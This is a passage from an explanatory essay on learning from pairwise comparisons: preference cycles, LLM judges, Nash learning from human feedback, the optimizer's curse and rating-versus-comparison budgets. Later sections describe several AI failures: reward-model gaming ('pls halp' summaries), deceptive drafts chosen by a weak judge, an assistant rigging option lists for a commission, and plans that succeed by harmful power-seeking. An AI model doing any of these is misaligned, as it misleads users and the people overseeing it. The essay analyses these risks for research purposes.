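When Regenwetter and colleagues applied limits of this kind to Tversky's gambles, six of Tversky's eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 sets of choices, both from the same student, broke the limits significantly, and a 5% false-alarm rate alone would produce two or three. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly generated choice patterns that broke the limits. They conclude that changing rankings and chance can account for most of the evidence for cycles in individuals, though they can't rule out that a mixture including some cyclical preferences would fit the same data.

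Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, later found cycles that are harder to dismiss. They designed lotteries around a paradox in probability, which three tickets can illustrate. Each ticket pays one of three equally likely amounts: €2, €4 or €9 for the first, €1, €6 or €8 for the second, and €3, €5 or €7 for the third. All three pay €5 on average, but the first pays more than the second five times in nine, the second pays more than the third five times in nine, and the third pays more than the first five times in nine. Anyone who prefers whichever ticket is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclical preferences. Using similar lotteries, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after they considered explanations based on consistent but variable preferences. Individuals can therefore have cyclical preferences,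 but the best evidence comes from options designed to produce them.

### Cycles in language-model judges

The comparisons that developers collect from people seldom show how common cycles are. Detecting a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three answers, so a dataset with only one pair of answers per request can't reveal any. In Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire, which covered every pair, the median respondent broke transitivity in about 7% of the groups of three options.

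Language-model judges are easier to test, because they can compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took models three at a time and had each judge compare every pair of the models' answers to a standard set of requests, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4.0% of requests when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of requests, however different the models were. Picking the winner of each pair at random would produce cycles on 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. Both judges date from 2023, and today's may do better.

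When cycles appear mostly between closely matched options, a planner loses little by picking any of them. Averaging over many requests also tends to remove cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the requests. A few appeared when they asked about each pair only once, with the answers in random order. For ranking models, they recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This produced rankings slightly closer to those from human votes (a rank correlation of 96.4%) than comparing each model with a single reference model did (95.0%).

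Another approach, used in *ELSPR* (2025), is to filter cycles out of the data used to train judges. Earlier attempts to reduce cycles by rewording the judge's instructions had achieved little. Filtering makes sense if the cycles are judging mistakes, but it discards information about disagreement if they come from people who want different things.

### What a score model learns from a cycle

The usual comparator gives each option a score, so it can't represent the cycle at all. What it learns instead depends on how often each trip wins:

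| | Against Lisbon | Against Vienna | Against the cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Vienna | 10% | | 70% | 40% |
| Cottage | 60% | 30% | | 45% |

If each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each trip's total wins, so they rank Lisbon first, the cottage second and Vienna last. The fitted probabilities are 67% for Lisbon over Vienna, 47% for Vienna over the cottage and 37% for the cottage over Lisbon, each 23 points too low. The model leaves out the cycle entirely, so an assistant that relied on it would book Lisbon without any sign that people prefer the cottage to Lisbon.

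Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when data fit the model and what training recovers when they don't. Data fit if every option can be given a positive number so that the odds of one option beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. Multiplying the odds around a loop of options then cancels the numbers and gives 1. Here the odds are 9 to 1, 7 to 3 and 6 to 4, which multiply to 31.5, so these data don't fit. Data can also fail this test without containing a preference cycle.

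They also state that the data fit if, for each request, the process that produces the comparisons picks the winning answer and the losing answer independently of each other. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its share of the winners to its share of the losers. An answer that makes up 20% of the winners and 5% of the losers scores ln(4), or about 1.4. Data produced in other ways can also fit, but then some independent process would yield the same preference probabilities.

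A developer can meet the condition by having one model write good answers and another write bad ones separately. If she instead makes each good answer by editing a bad one, the two are linked, and Pukdee and colleagues regard this as a warning that the statistical model may not fit. The condition is harder to check in data from people, who usually see two answers from the same model and pick one.

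When the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average weights each pair by how often it was compared, which can change which option ranks first. If Lisbon and the cottage were compared more than three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted scores would put the cottage first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

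Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on simulated comparisons that either fitted the model or didn't, with the same best-fitting scores in both cases. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the data that fitted, and from 10.2 to 6.6 for the data that didn't. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases. A planner can still use scores that give inaccurate probabilities if they put the options in the right order, but when the comparisons form a cycle, no right order exists.

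### The minimax equilibrium

Christiano handles cycles by treating the comparison as a game. Two players each name a trip, and the player whose trip the person prefers wins. The minimax equilibrium is a strategy for choosing trips that no other strategy beats on average. In a cycle, this strategy has to be random, because any fixed choice loses to another trip.

Define a trip's lead over another as its share of wins minus its share of losses. Lisbon's lead over Vienna is 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8, Vienna's over the cottage is 0.4, and the cottage's over Lisbon is 0.2. If the assistant books Lisbon, Vienna and the cottage with probabilities a, b and c, each trip's average lead over this mixture is:

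Lisbon: 0.8b - 0.2c

Vienna: 0.4c - 0.8a

Cottage: 0.2a - 0.4b

If any of these were positive, a rival could beat the mixture by always naming that trip. In this example all three must be zero. The first gives c = 4b and the second gives c = 2a, so a = 2b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, b is 1/7, a is 2/7 and c is 4/7. The assistant books Lisbon 29% of the time, Vienna 14% and the cottage 57%, and every trip beats this mixture exactly half the time.

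Total wins put Lisbon first because they weight every opponent equally, so half of Lisbon's comparisons are against Vienna, which it beats by a wide margin. The equilibrium assumes a rival who chooses well. Such a rival seldom picks Vienna, because it loses so badly to Lisbon. Lisbon therefore rarely gets its easy win, and the cottage is fairly safe because only Vienna beats it.

The equilibrium has a practical advantage over average win rates when a list contains near-duplicates. Suppose the assistant adds a second trip to Vienna that is just as good as the first. Lisbon easily beats both, so its average rises from 65% to 73%. Vienna's average rises from 40% to 43% and the cottage's falls from 45% to 40%, so Vienna overtakes the cottage. In the equilibrium, the two Vienna trips share the original 14%.

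But the equilibrium can also make the assistant choose a trip more often when that trip does worse in the comparisons, because each trip's probability is proportional to the lead between the other two. Suppose Lisbon beat Vienna only 60% of the time instead of 90%. The leads would be 0.2 for Lisbon over Vienna, 0.4 for Vienna over the cottage and 0.2 for the cottage over Lisbon, and the assistant would book Lisbon 50% of the time, up from 29%. This makes sense in a game, since Vienna is now a usable reply to the cottage and Lisbon still beats Vienna, but it is hard to explain to someone who just wants to book a holiday.

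Christiano defends the equilibrium by arguing that no rival reliably outperforms any option it might select. For any such option x and any rival y, there is some plausible option, possibly x or y itself, against which x does at least as well as y does. Vienna is the weakest case because it loses to Lisbon nine times in ten. Lisbon still doesn't reliably outperform it, because Vienna beats the cottage 70% of the time and Lisbon beats it only 40% of the time. Christiano thought this property was basically enough to make him happy with an AI system's behaviour.

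He thought the equilibrium was the only solution that could be sensible if a planner has only comparisons, but he also thought it might not be sensible. The example supports this concern, because one time in seven the assistant would book Vienna for someone who would almost certainly rather go to Lisbon. Vienna does well against the cottage, but that would hardly matter to her because she isn't going to the cottage.

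### Training towards the equilibrium

Christiano suggested finding the equilibrium with the techniques that programs use to learn two-player games. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) did this for language models. Its comparator reads a request and two answers and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Since the comparator doesn't score each answer separately, it can represent cycles. The method then trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against any other model.

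They illustrate the advantage with three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A model trained on scores would give everyone the same answer, and a tiny change in the numbers of each type could change which one. The equilibrium gives the three answers nearly equal chances, which shift only slightly when those numbers do.

A model that learns only to beat its current self can cycle through the same answers without settling. If it mostly picks Lisbon, it learns to pick the cottage, then Vienna, then Lisbon again. Averaging all the past versions solves the problem in theory, but storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues instead train the current model against a blend of itself and the starting model. In each step, each writes an answer, the comparator estimates how likely the current model's answer is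 to win, and training makes answers with a high chance of winning more likely. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point. For a simplified model that stores a separate probability for every answer, they prove that the latest version approaches the equilibrium of this penalised game, so the old versions don't need to be stored.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising online posts, with a large language model as the judge. The best version, whose opponent was only lightly blended with the starting model, won 59.8% of comparisons against a conventionally trained model. A version that played only against its current self won 48.9%, and one that played only against the starting model won 14.8%. The six blends they tried won between 28.4% and 59.8%, so picking the best one overstates the method's performance. They say they weren't trying to show that the method is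 superior, since the two approaches relied on different learned models and they hadn't tuned the settings. The best version also beat each of the other 13 models in the test, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method chooses well when there is a cycle.

Later work has mostly tried to make the training simpler and more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a basic form of self-play and proves that the model's latest version converges with high probability, but the proof also suggests that training could be unstable. To address this, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which adds a proximal point method. The model plays against itself while a penalty keeps it close to a recent version, and that version is then updated. The paper also tests Nash Prox on language models.

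A planner choosing among three trips can solve the equations directly, so it doesn't need this training. Training matters when the options are all the answers a model could write. Even then, the way Nash learning handles disagreement is a stronger reason to use it than cycles are, since Gölz and colleagues found that it has the lowest possible distortion whether or not there is a cycle.

### Whether there is a preference to satisfy

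A critic can object that there is no right answer for any of these methods to find. If the traveller prefers Lisbon to Vienna, Vienna to the cottage and the cottage to Lisbon, she would rather have a different trip whatever the assistant books. On this view, she has no preference among the three for it to satisfy. The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is the *money pump*, which Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe. Suppose she has a ticket for the cottage and would pay €5 to swap it for Vienna, another €5 to swap Vienna for Lisbon, and another €5 to swap Lisbon for the cottage. She would end up with the cottage again, €15 poorer and willing to repeat the same trades. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt, most theorists conclude that such preferences are irrational, though some disagree.

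Despite this objection, the assistant still has to do something. Declining to book is also a choice, and if staying at home loses to all three trips, it is the only choice that is clearly wrong. The objection is also weaker for groups. Condorcet's three friends each know exactly what they want, but for every trip, a majority prefers another one. The equilibrium gives each trip a one-in-three chance, which is the same as drawing lots, and people have long accepted that as a fair way to settle such disputes.

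When one person's comparisons form a cycle, the right response depends on the cause. If her rankings change with her circumstances, like those of the academic with three classrooms, the assistant should find out which circumstances apply today, and the cycle will disappear. If she has been switching between judging trips by price and by sunshine, the assistant can show her all three together and point out the conflict. One of Tversky's students, shown his own cycle, said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but when he heard the rule that had produced it, he called the rule a reasonable way to choose. She may not want to give up her rule either.

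The assistant could also ask her to score each trip on its own. Scores always produce a winner or a tie, which people who think cycles are irrational may see as a reason to prefer absolute judgements. But scoring removes the cycle by making her decide how much sunshine is worth in euros, which her rule let her avoid. If she finds that hard, her scores may be little better than guesses, and the assistant won't be able to tell from them whether she has resolved the conflict.

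If the cycle remains after all this, the assistant needs a rule for breaking it. Randomising makes most sense when it books many trips or serves many people, since a mixture then gives each competing preference a share. For a single booking, the assistant could choose the trip whose worst defeat is narrowest. Lisbon's worst result is 40%, against 30% for the cottage and 10% for Vienna, so it would book Lisbon. Lisbon also has the most total wins, but the equilibrium gives it only the second-highest probability.

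## Where the candidate options come from

Every rule for choosing among Lisbon, Vienna and the cottage takes the three trips as given. If the traveller's best option was a walking holiday in Slovenia that the assistant never thought of, comparing the three will not reveal it.

The same limit applies when a language model writes the candidates. Suppose one draft plan in a thousand is good, and the assistant always recognises a good one. The chance that n independent drafts include at least one good plan is 1 - 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for 16 drafts and 63% for 1,000. Better judgement can't raise this chance, because it depends only on the number of drafts and how often the model writes a good one. If one draft in 50 were good, the chance for 16 drafts would be 28%.

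### Choosing, improving and searching

The simplest planner completes all its candidates before picking one. Developers call this *best-of-n sampling* when a language model writes n answers and a judge selects the best. This method suits comparison well because the judge sees complete options for the same situation.

A planner can also start with one candidate and improve it, changing one thing at a time and keeping whichever version is better. Suppose a plan is good only if it gets ten yes-or-no decisions right. A random draft gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts, but a planner that tests each decision separately needs only ten comparisons. If each comparison has a 20% chance of being wrong, the planner gets all ten decisions right 11% of the time. Repeating each comparison three times and following the majority raises that to 33% and takes 30 comparisons.

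This works only if the planner can judge each decision separately. An early flight and a hotel near the airport may be a good idea only together. Changing either one alone makes the plan worse, so a planner that starts with neither will never find the combination.

Other planners search through unfinished plans. With five possible activities for each of seven days, the traveller has 78,125 possible itineraries. If the assistant builds itineraries day by day and keeps only the five most promising each time, it has to look at only 155, most of them incomplete. To choose which ones to keep, it has to estimate how well the rest of the week could go. Chess programs do something similar when they score a position in the middle of a game.

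A ranking is still enough if all the partial plans cover the same days of the same trip. But if the assistant has to decide whether to extend a three-day plan for Lisbon or a two-day plan for Vienna, or has to average over sunny and rainy weeks, it needs scores with a common zero, meaningful distances between them, or both. Comparisons within each situation don't set a common zero, so a planner that searches widely needs something close to the general estimate of value that comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. It may still be able to learn that estimate from comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' test on competition problems, a model trained on comparisons guided the search about as well as one trained on scores.

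### When good plans are extremely rare

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Raemon paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth about asking an AI system for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth thinks many people imagine reading 100 such plans and finding about half of them reasonable. He objects that the number of possible plans is astronomical, that most of them would fail, and that most of the rest would work by acquiring power in ways that are bad for people. So even a reader who could recognise a good plan would have to read a great many to find one.

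Richard Ngo replied in the comments that the same argument clearly fails for winning a chess game, so anyone making it needs to explain why curing cancer is different. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can write out a full plan for biological research, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. The plan has to include a reasoner that decides what to do next. Someone comparing two such plans therefore has to predict how well each reasoner will decide.

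Two further commenters, an optimist and a sceptic, argued about whether the rarity of good plans matters. The optimist saw little difference between 1% of plans being good and 0.00000001%. Picking out a plan takes about 7 bits of information in the first case and 33 in the second, where one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide. The sceptic replied that if it takes 10 hours to judge a plan, a person would have to judge about 10⁸ plans before approving one, which would take roughly 100,000 years. (The true figure is worse, since 0.00000001% is one in 10¹⁰, which means more than 10 million years.)

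The optimist answered that the judge doesn't have to wait for a good plan. She can rank bad ones, and the system can move towards those she ranks higher. The example was a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip in work by Christiano and colleagues. If people had judged only whether each attempt was a backflip, nearly every answer would have been no, and the robot would have had little to learn from. Instead, they chose which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning From Human Preferences*, the training took 900 bits of feedback.

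This reply makes the task possible but very slow. At 10 hours each, 900 comparisons would take one person about four and a half years of full-time work. The optimist thought that real plans would need more than 33 bits, and gave a 50% chance that the figure was between 1,000 and 100,000. At one bit per comparison, that range would take 5 to 500 years, and most comparisons yield less than one bit. Many people could share the work, and a model trained to imitate them could then make further comparisons.

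The sceptic agreed that ranking would help, but doubted that it would help enough. A program that loses 99.999% of its games of go may have a basic flaw and win the rest by luck, which leaves no skill to build on. Some problems give no hint that an answer is nearly right. A hash function, for example, scrambles its input so that a close guess looks no better than a wild one. The optimist accepted that there were exceptions, and claimed only that most problems of the kind found in machine learning can be solved once a system can recognise good answers.

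Ranking bad plans is useful when the better-looking ones are closer to being good. A half-turn in the air is a step towards a backflip, and some failed cancer treatments are probably more promising than others, so the reply is convincing up to a point. But it assumes that the judge can tell which of two bad plans is closer to being good. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, users preferred the more helpful of two plans barely more often than chance, on tasks that took three minutes. A search guided by such poor comparisons would mostly move towards plans that look good.

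The optimist also suggested that a very advanced system could find plans people would approve of by modelling those people very accurately. That may be true, but such a system would already have solved the prediction problem, and the main attraction of comparison is avoiding that problem.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

A long list also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose ten trips are equally good and the assistant's estimate of each has an independent error with standard deviation s. The assistant will usually have overrated the trip with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, it overrates that trip by about 1.5s on average with ten trips and 3.2s with 1,000. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. Errors shared by every trip don't contribute to it.

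The winner's curse does no harm if the assistant only has to pick one of ten equally good trips. But suppose each trip is worth 50, staying at home is worth 60, and s is 10. The winning trip's estimated value will average about 65, so the assistant will often book a trip that leaves the traveller 10 points worse off than staying at home. A second, independent judgement of the winner fixes this, because its errors didn't affect the selection. Comparing each trip with staying at home doesn't fix it if the assistant then relies on the largest estimated advantage.

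When the trips do differ in value, some of the winner's apparent lead is real. The table shows the case where the trips' true values and the assistant's errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Number of trips | Winner's apparent lead over the average trip | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 11 |
| 100 | 35 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 23 |

Half of the apparent lead is error, but a longer list still leads to a better choice. This changes if the assistant knows some trips much better than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which shows that picking the highest estimate can predictably select the wrong option in such cases. Suppose trips are worth 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The assistant knows that Lisbon is worth 75, and it estimates that a remote island is worth 80, with a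 standard error of 20. The island's estimate is 20 points above average, but the assistant should expect only a fifth of that difference to be real, because the variance of true values is 100 and the variance of the errors is 400. Its best guess for the island is therefore 64, so it should book Lisbon.

Longer lists can also lead to worse choices if some candidates exploit the judge's weaknesses. Suppose that one draft in a thousand is good, as before, and that another one in a thousand is worthless but so well written that the judge always picks it. The assistant then ends up with a good plan only if its list includes a good draft and no deceptive one:

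P(good plan chosen) = 0.999ⁿ - 0.998ⁿ

This figure is 1.6% for 16 drafts, peaks at 25% for about 700, and falls to 23% for 1,000 and 0.7% for 5,000. Beyond the peak, adding drafts mostly creates more chances for the judge to be misled.

Training a model against a judge can produce the same rise and fall. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that a reward model would score highly, and varied how far each model could move from its starting point. The further a model moved, the higher its summaries scored. People preferred the summaries from models that had moved a little, but liked them less as the models moved further. Some of the worst summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp", which apparently raised their scores.

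Best-of-n sampling limits how often the judge can select a rare kind of deceptive draft, a limit that this kind of training lacks. If a model writes such a draft with probability p, the chance that one appears among n drafts, and so the chance that the judge selects one, is at most np. With 16 drafts, a trick the model would use once in a million attempts can succeed at most 16 times in a million. Training can make the same trick common, which is why developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point.

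Even without deception, a judge is more likely to pick wrongly from a longer list, as Zhou and Li's test showed. A planner with a weak judge may therefore gain more from a better source of candidates than from more candidates.

### How the list shapes the choice

The list can also change what people prefer. Suppose the traveller is choosing between a hotel that costs €90 a night and is 20 minutes from the centre and one that costs €140 and is 5 minutes away. A booking site then adds a third at €150, 8 minutes away. Hardly anyone will choose this *decoy*, since the €140 hotel is cheaper and closer, but adding it makes the €140 hotel look like a good deal. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy can increase the share of people who choose the option that beats it. The effect is most reliable when numbers describe the options, and often doesn't appear when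 people see or try the products themselves.

An assistant can avoid decoys by showing her two hotels at a time, since her choice between the first two can't depend on one she hasn't seen. But if her preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can determine her choice. Suppose she prefers Lisbon to Vienna, Vienna to the cottage and the cottage to Lisbon. If the assistant asks her to choose between two of the trips, and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For example, if it starts with Lisbon and Vienna, she picks Lisbon, and then picks the cottage over Lisbon.

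Someone who controls the list can influence her without decoys or cycles. If the assistant earns a commission on Lisbon, it can offer Lisbon alongside two dreadful alternatives. She will choose Lisbon, and her choice will be reliable and sensible given the list. Data from such choices will make it look as if she loves Lisbon. Scoring each trip separately would give some protection, because a mediocre trip might get a mediocre score even when the alternatives are worse. But her scores also depend on what she thinks is normal.

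Christiano's proposal removes one incentive to rig the list. Each training step holds the opposing action fixed, so the model isn't rewarded for making that action worse. That protection disappears if developers reward an assistant whenever the traveller accepts the option it recommends from a list it wrote. The traveller can then add her own trips, get candidates from a second source, or ask for a random sample of the trips the assistant rejected. The random sample is especially useful because it can show whether the assistant is leaving out trips she would have preferred.

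### Rating first and comparing later

When the pool of candidates is large, most comparisons do little to identify the best one. For example, knowing which of the two worst trips is better tells you almost nothing about which trip is best. Two papers from 2026 therefore use ratings to quickly separate promising candidates from poor ones, and comparisons to rank the promising ones.

*The Benefits of Diversity*, by Fageot and colleagues, does this with a statistical model called SCoRa. Each item a has a score θ(a), and the model also learns θ₀, the threshold that people rate items against. The probability of an answer r when someone compares b with c, and of a rating t for a, are proportional to

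Comparison: f(r) × exp(r(θ(b) - θ(c)))

Rating: g(t) × exp(t(θ(a) - θ₀))

The functions f and g describe the format of the answers. If people can answer only 1 or -1, and both are equally likely for equal items, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the scores on a different scale. Other choices of f and g allow people to say how much better one item is or to rate items on a sliding scale. Because both kinds of answer depend on the same scores, one calculation can use both.

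The paper proves that under SCoRa, if someone changes an answer in favour of Lisbon over Vienna, Lisbon's estimated lead can't shrink. When answers have a fixed maximum size, a few changed answers can move the scores only by a limited amount, which offers some protection against careless or malicious judges.

The first simulations used 100 items with normally distributed scores. The computer chose items at random, and a rating used as much of the budget as a comparison. Mixing ratings and comparisons brought no benefit. All the methods became more accurate as the budget grew, and comparisons alone were slightly more accurate than the other methods.

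The researchers then looked for a realistic setting where mixing ratings and comparisons would help. They made a few items far better or worse than the rest, gave much more weight to accuracy about the best items, and made each comparison use three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. The computer collected ratings first, then mostly compared items with high ratings. In one version, with two possible answers to each question and a budget of 100,000 units, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

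Ratings alone do badly here because the best items are all far above the threshold. Items 10 and 20 points above it both get a thumbs-up practically every time, so even 1,000 ratings of each can't show which is better. With comparisons alone, at eight units each, the budget allows 12,500 comparisons, but if the computer pairs items at random, only about 25 will be between two of the top five. Some of the mixture's advantage may therefore come from choosing better pairs, which a planner could also do by using early comparisons to choose later pairs.

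The budget also requires far more judgments than one person could provide. Splitting it evenly between the two formats means 500 ratings of every item and 6,250 comparisons. According to the paper, expecting even several independent ratings of the same item from one user is unrealistic. The judges were simulated, and in the mixing experiments their answers followed the model's assumptions exactly. The results show that mixing can help under these conditions, but not how much it would help with real people.

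Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, address a limited budget more directly. Their method aims to find the best k items in a pool, such as the three best of 100 trips. After each answer, it selects the next question, which can be a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating of one item or a comparison of two. The two types of question may differ in cost and accuracy.

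They measure success by the *expected opportunity cost*, which is how much less the selected items are worth, on average, than the true best k. If the three best trips are worth 90, 88 and 85, replacing the 85 with a trip worth 84 loses 1 point, while replacing it with one worth 40 loses 45. A measure that counted only exactly correct selections would treat both mistakes as equally bad.

The model tracks how its estimates for different items are connected. Suppose A has beaten B and C has beaten D. If B then beats C, the model raises its estimate of A and lowers its estimate of D, although neither was in that comparison. A later thumbs-up for B would also change its estimates of A, C and D.

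The method selects questions by estimating the *mismatch loss* of each item. For an item currently in the top k, this is the expected loss from wrongly including it, and for any other item, the expected loss from wrongly leaving it out. Calculating these losses exactly is impractical because the cutoff depends on the values of all the other items. Goldberger and Rudi instead use a single threshold, reset each round so that the expected number of items above it is k. The method then selects the question that most reduces the total loss relative to the question's cost. Early on, it tends to select ratings, which give a rough picture of the pool. It gradually shifts to comparisons as it focuses on items near the cutoff.

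Near the end of the budget, the method can switch to a simpler rule, which is to choose the question that would most improve the selection if the process stopped after the next answer. This rule works poorly at the start because it gives no value to a question whose answer can't change the current selection, even if the answer would help the method choose better questions later.

Goldberger and Rudi also describe a mistake they made themselves. Ratings, unlike comparisons, contain information about the average value of the whole pool. Learning the average makes the estimate of every item more certain, so a method that selects questions to increase certainty will select too many ratings. Their measure assigns no value to learning the average, because the average is a context offset. For an assistant that also has to decide whether any of the trips is worth taking, learning it would have some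 value.

They prove that the first stage of their method would eventually find the right items if the budget were unlimited. In simulations, the full method beat the existing alternatives, which they describe as limited. It has not yet been shown to work with real evaluators, whose answers may not fit the model. In particular, the model can't represent preferences that form a cycle. The method also can only find options that are already in its starting pool, so if the walking holiday in Slovenia isn't there, the method will miss it however the budget is spent.
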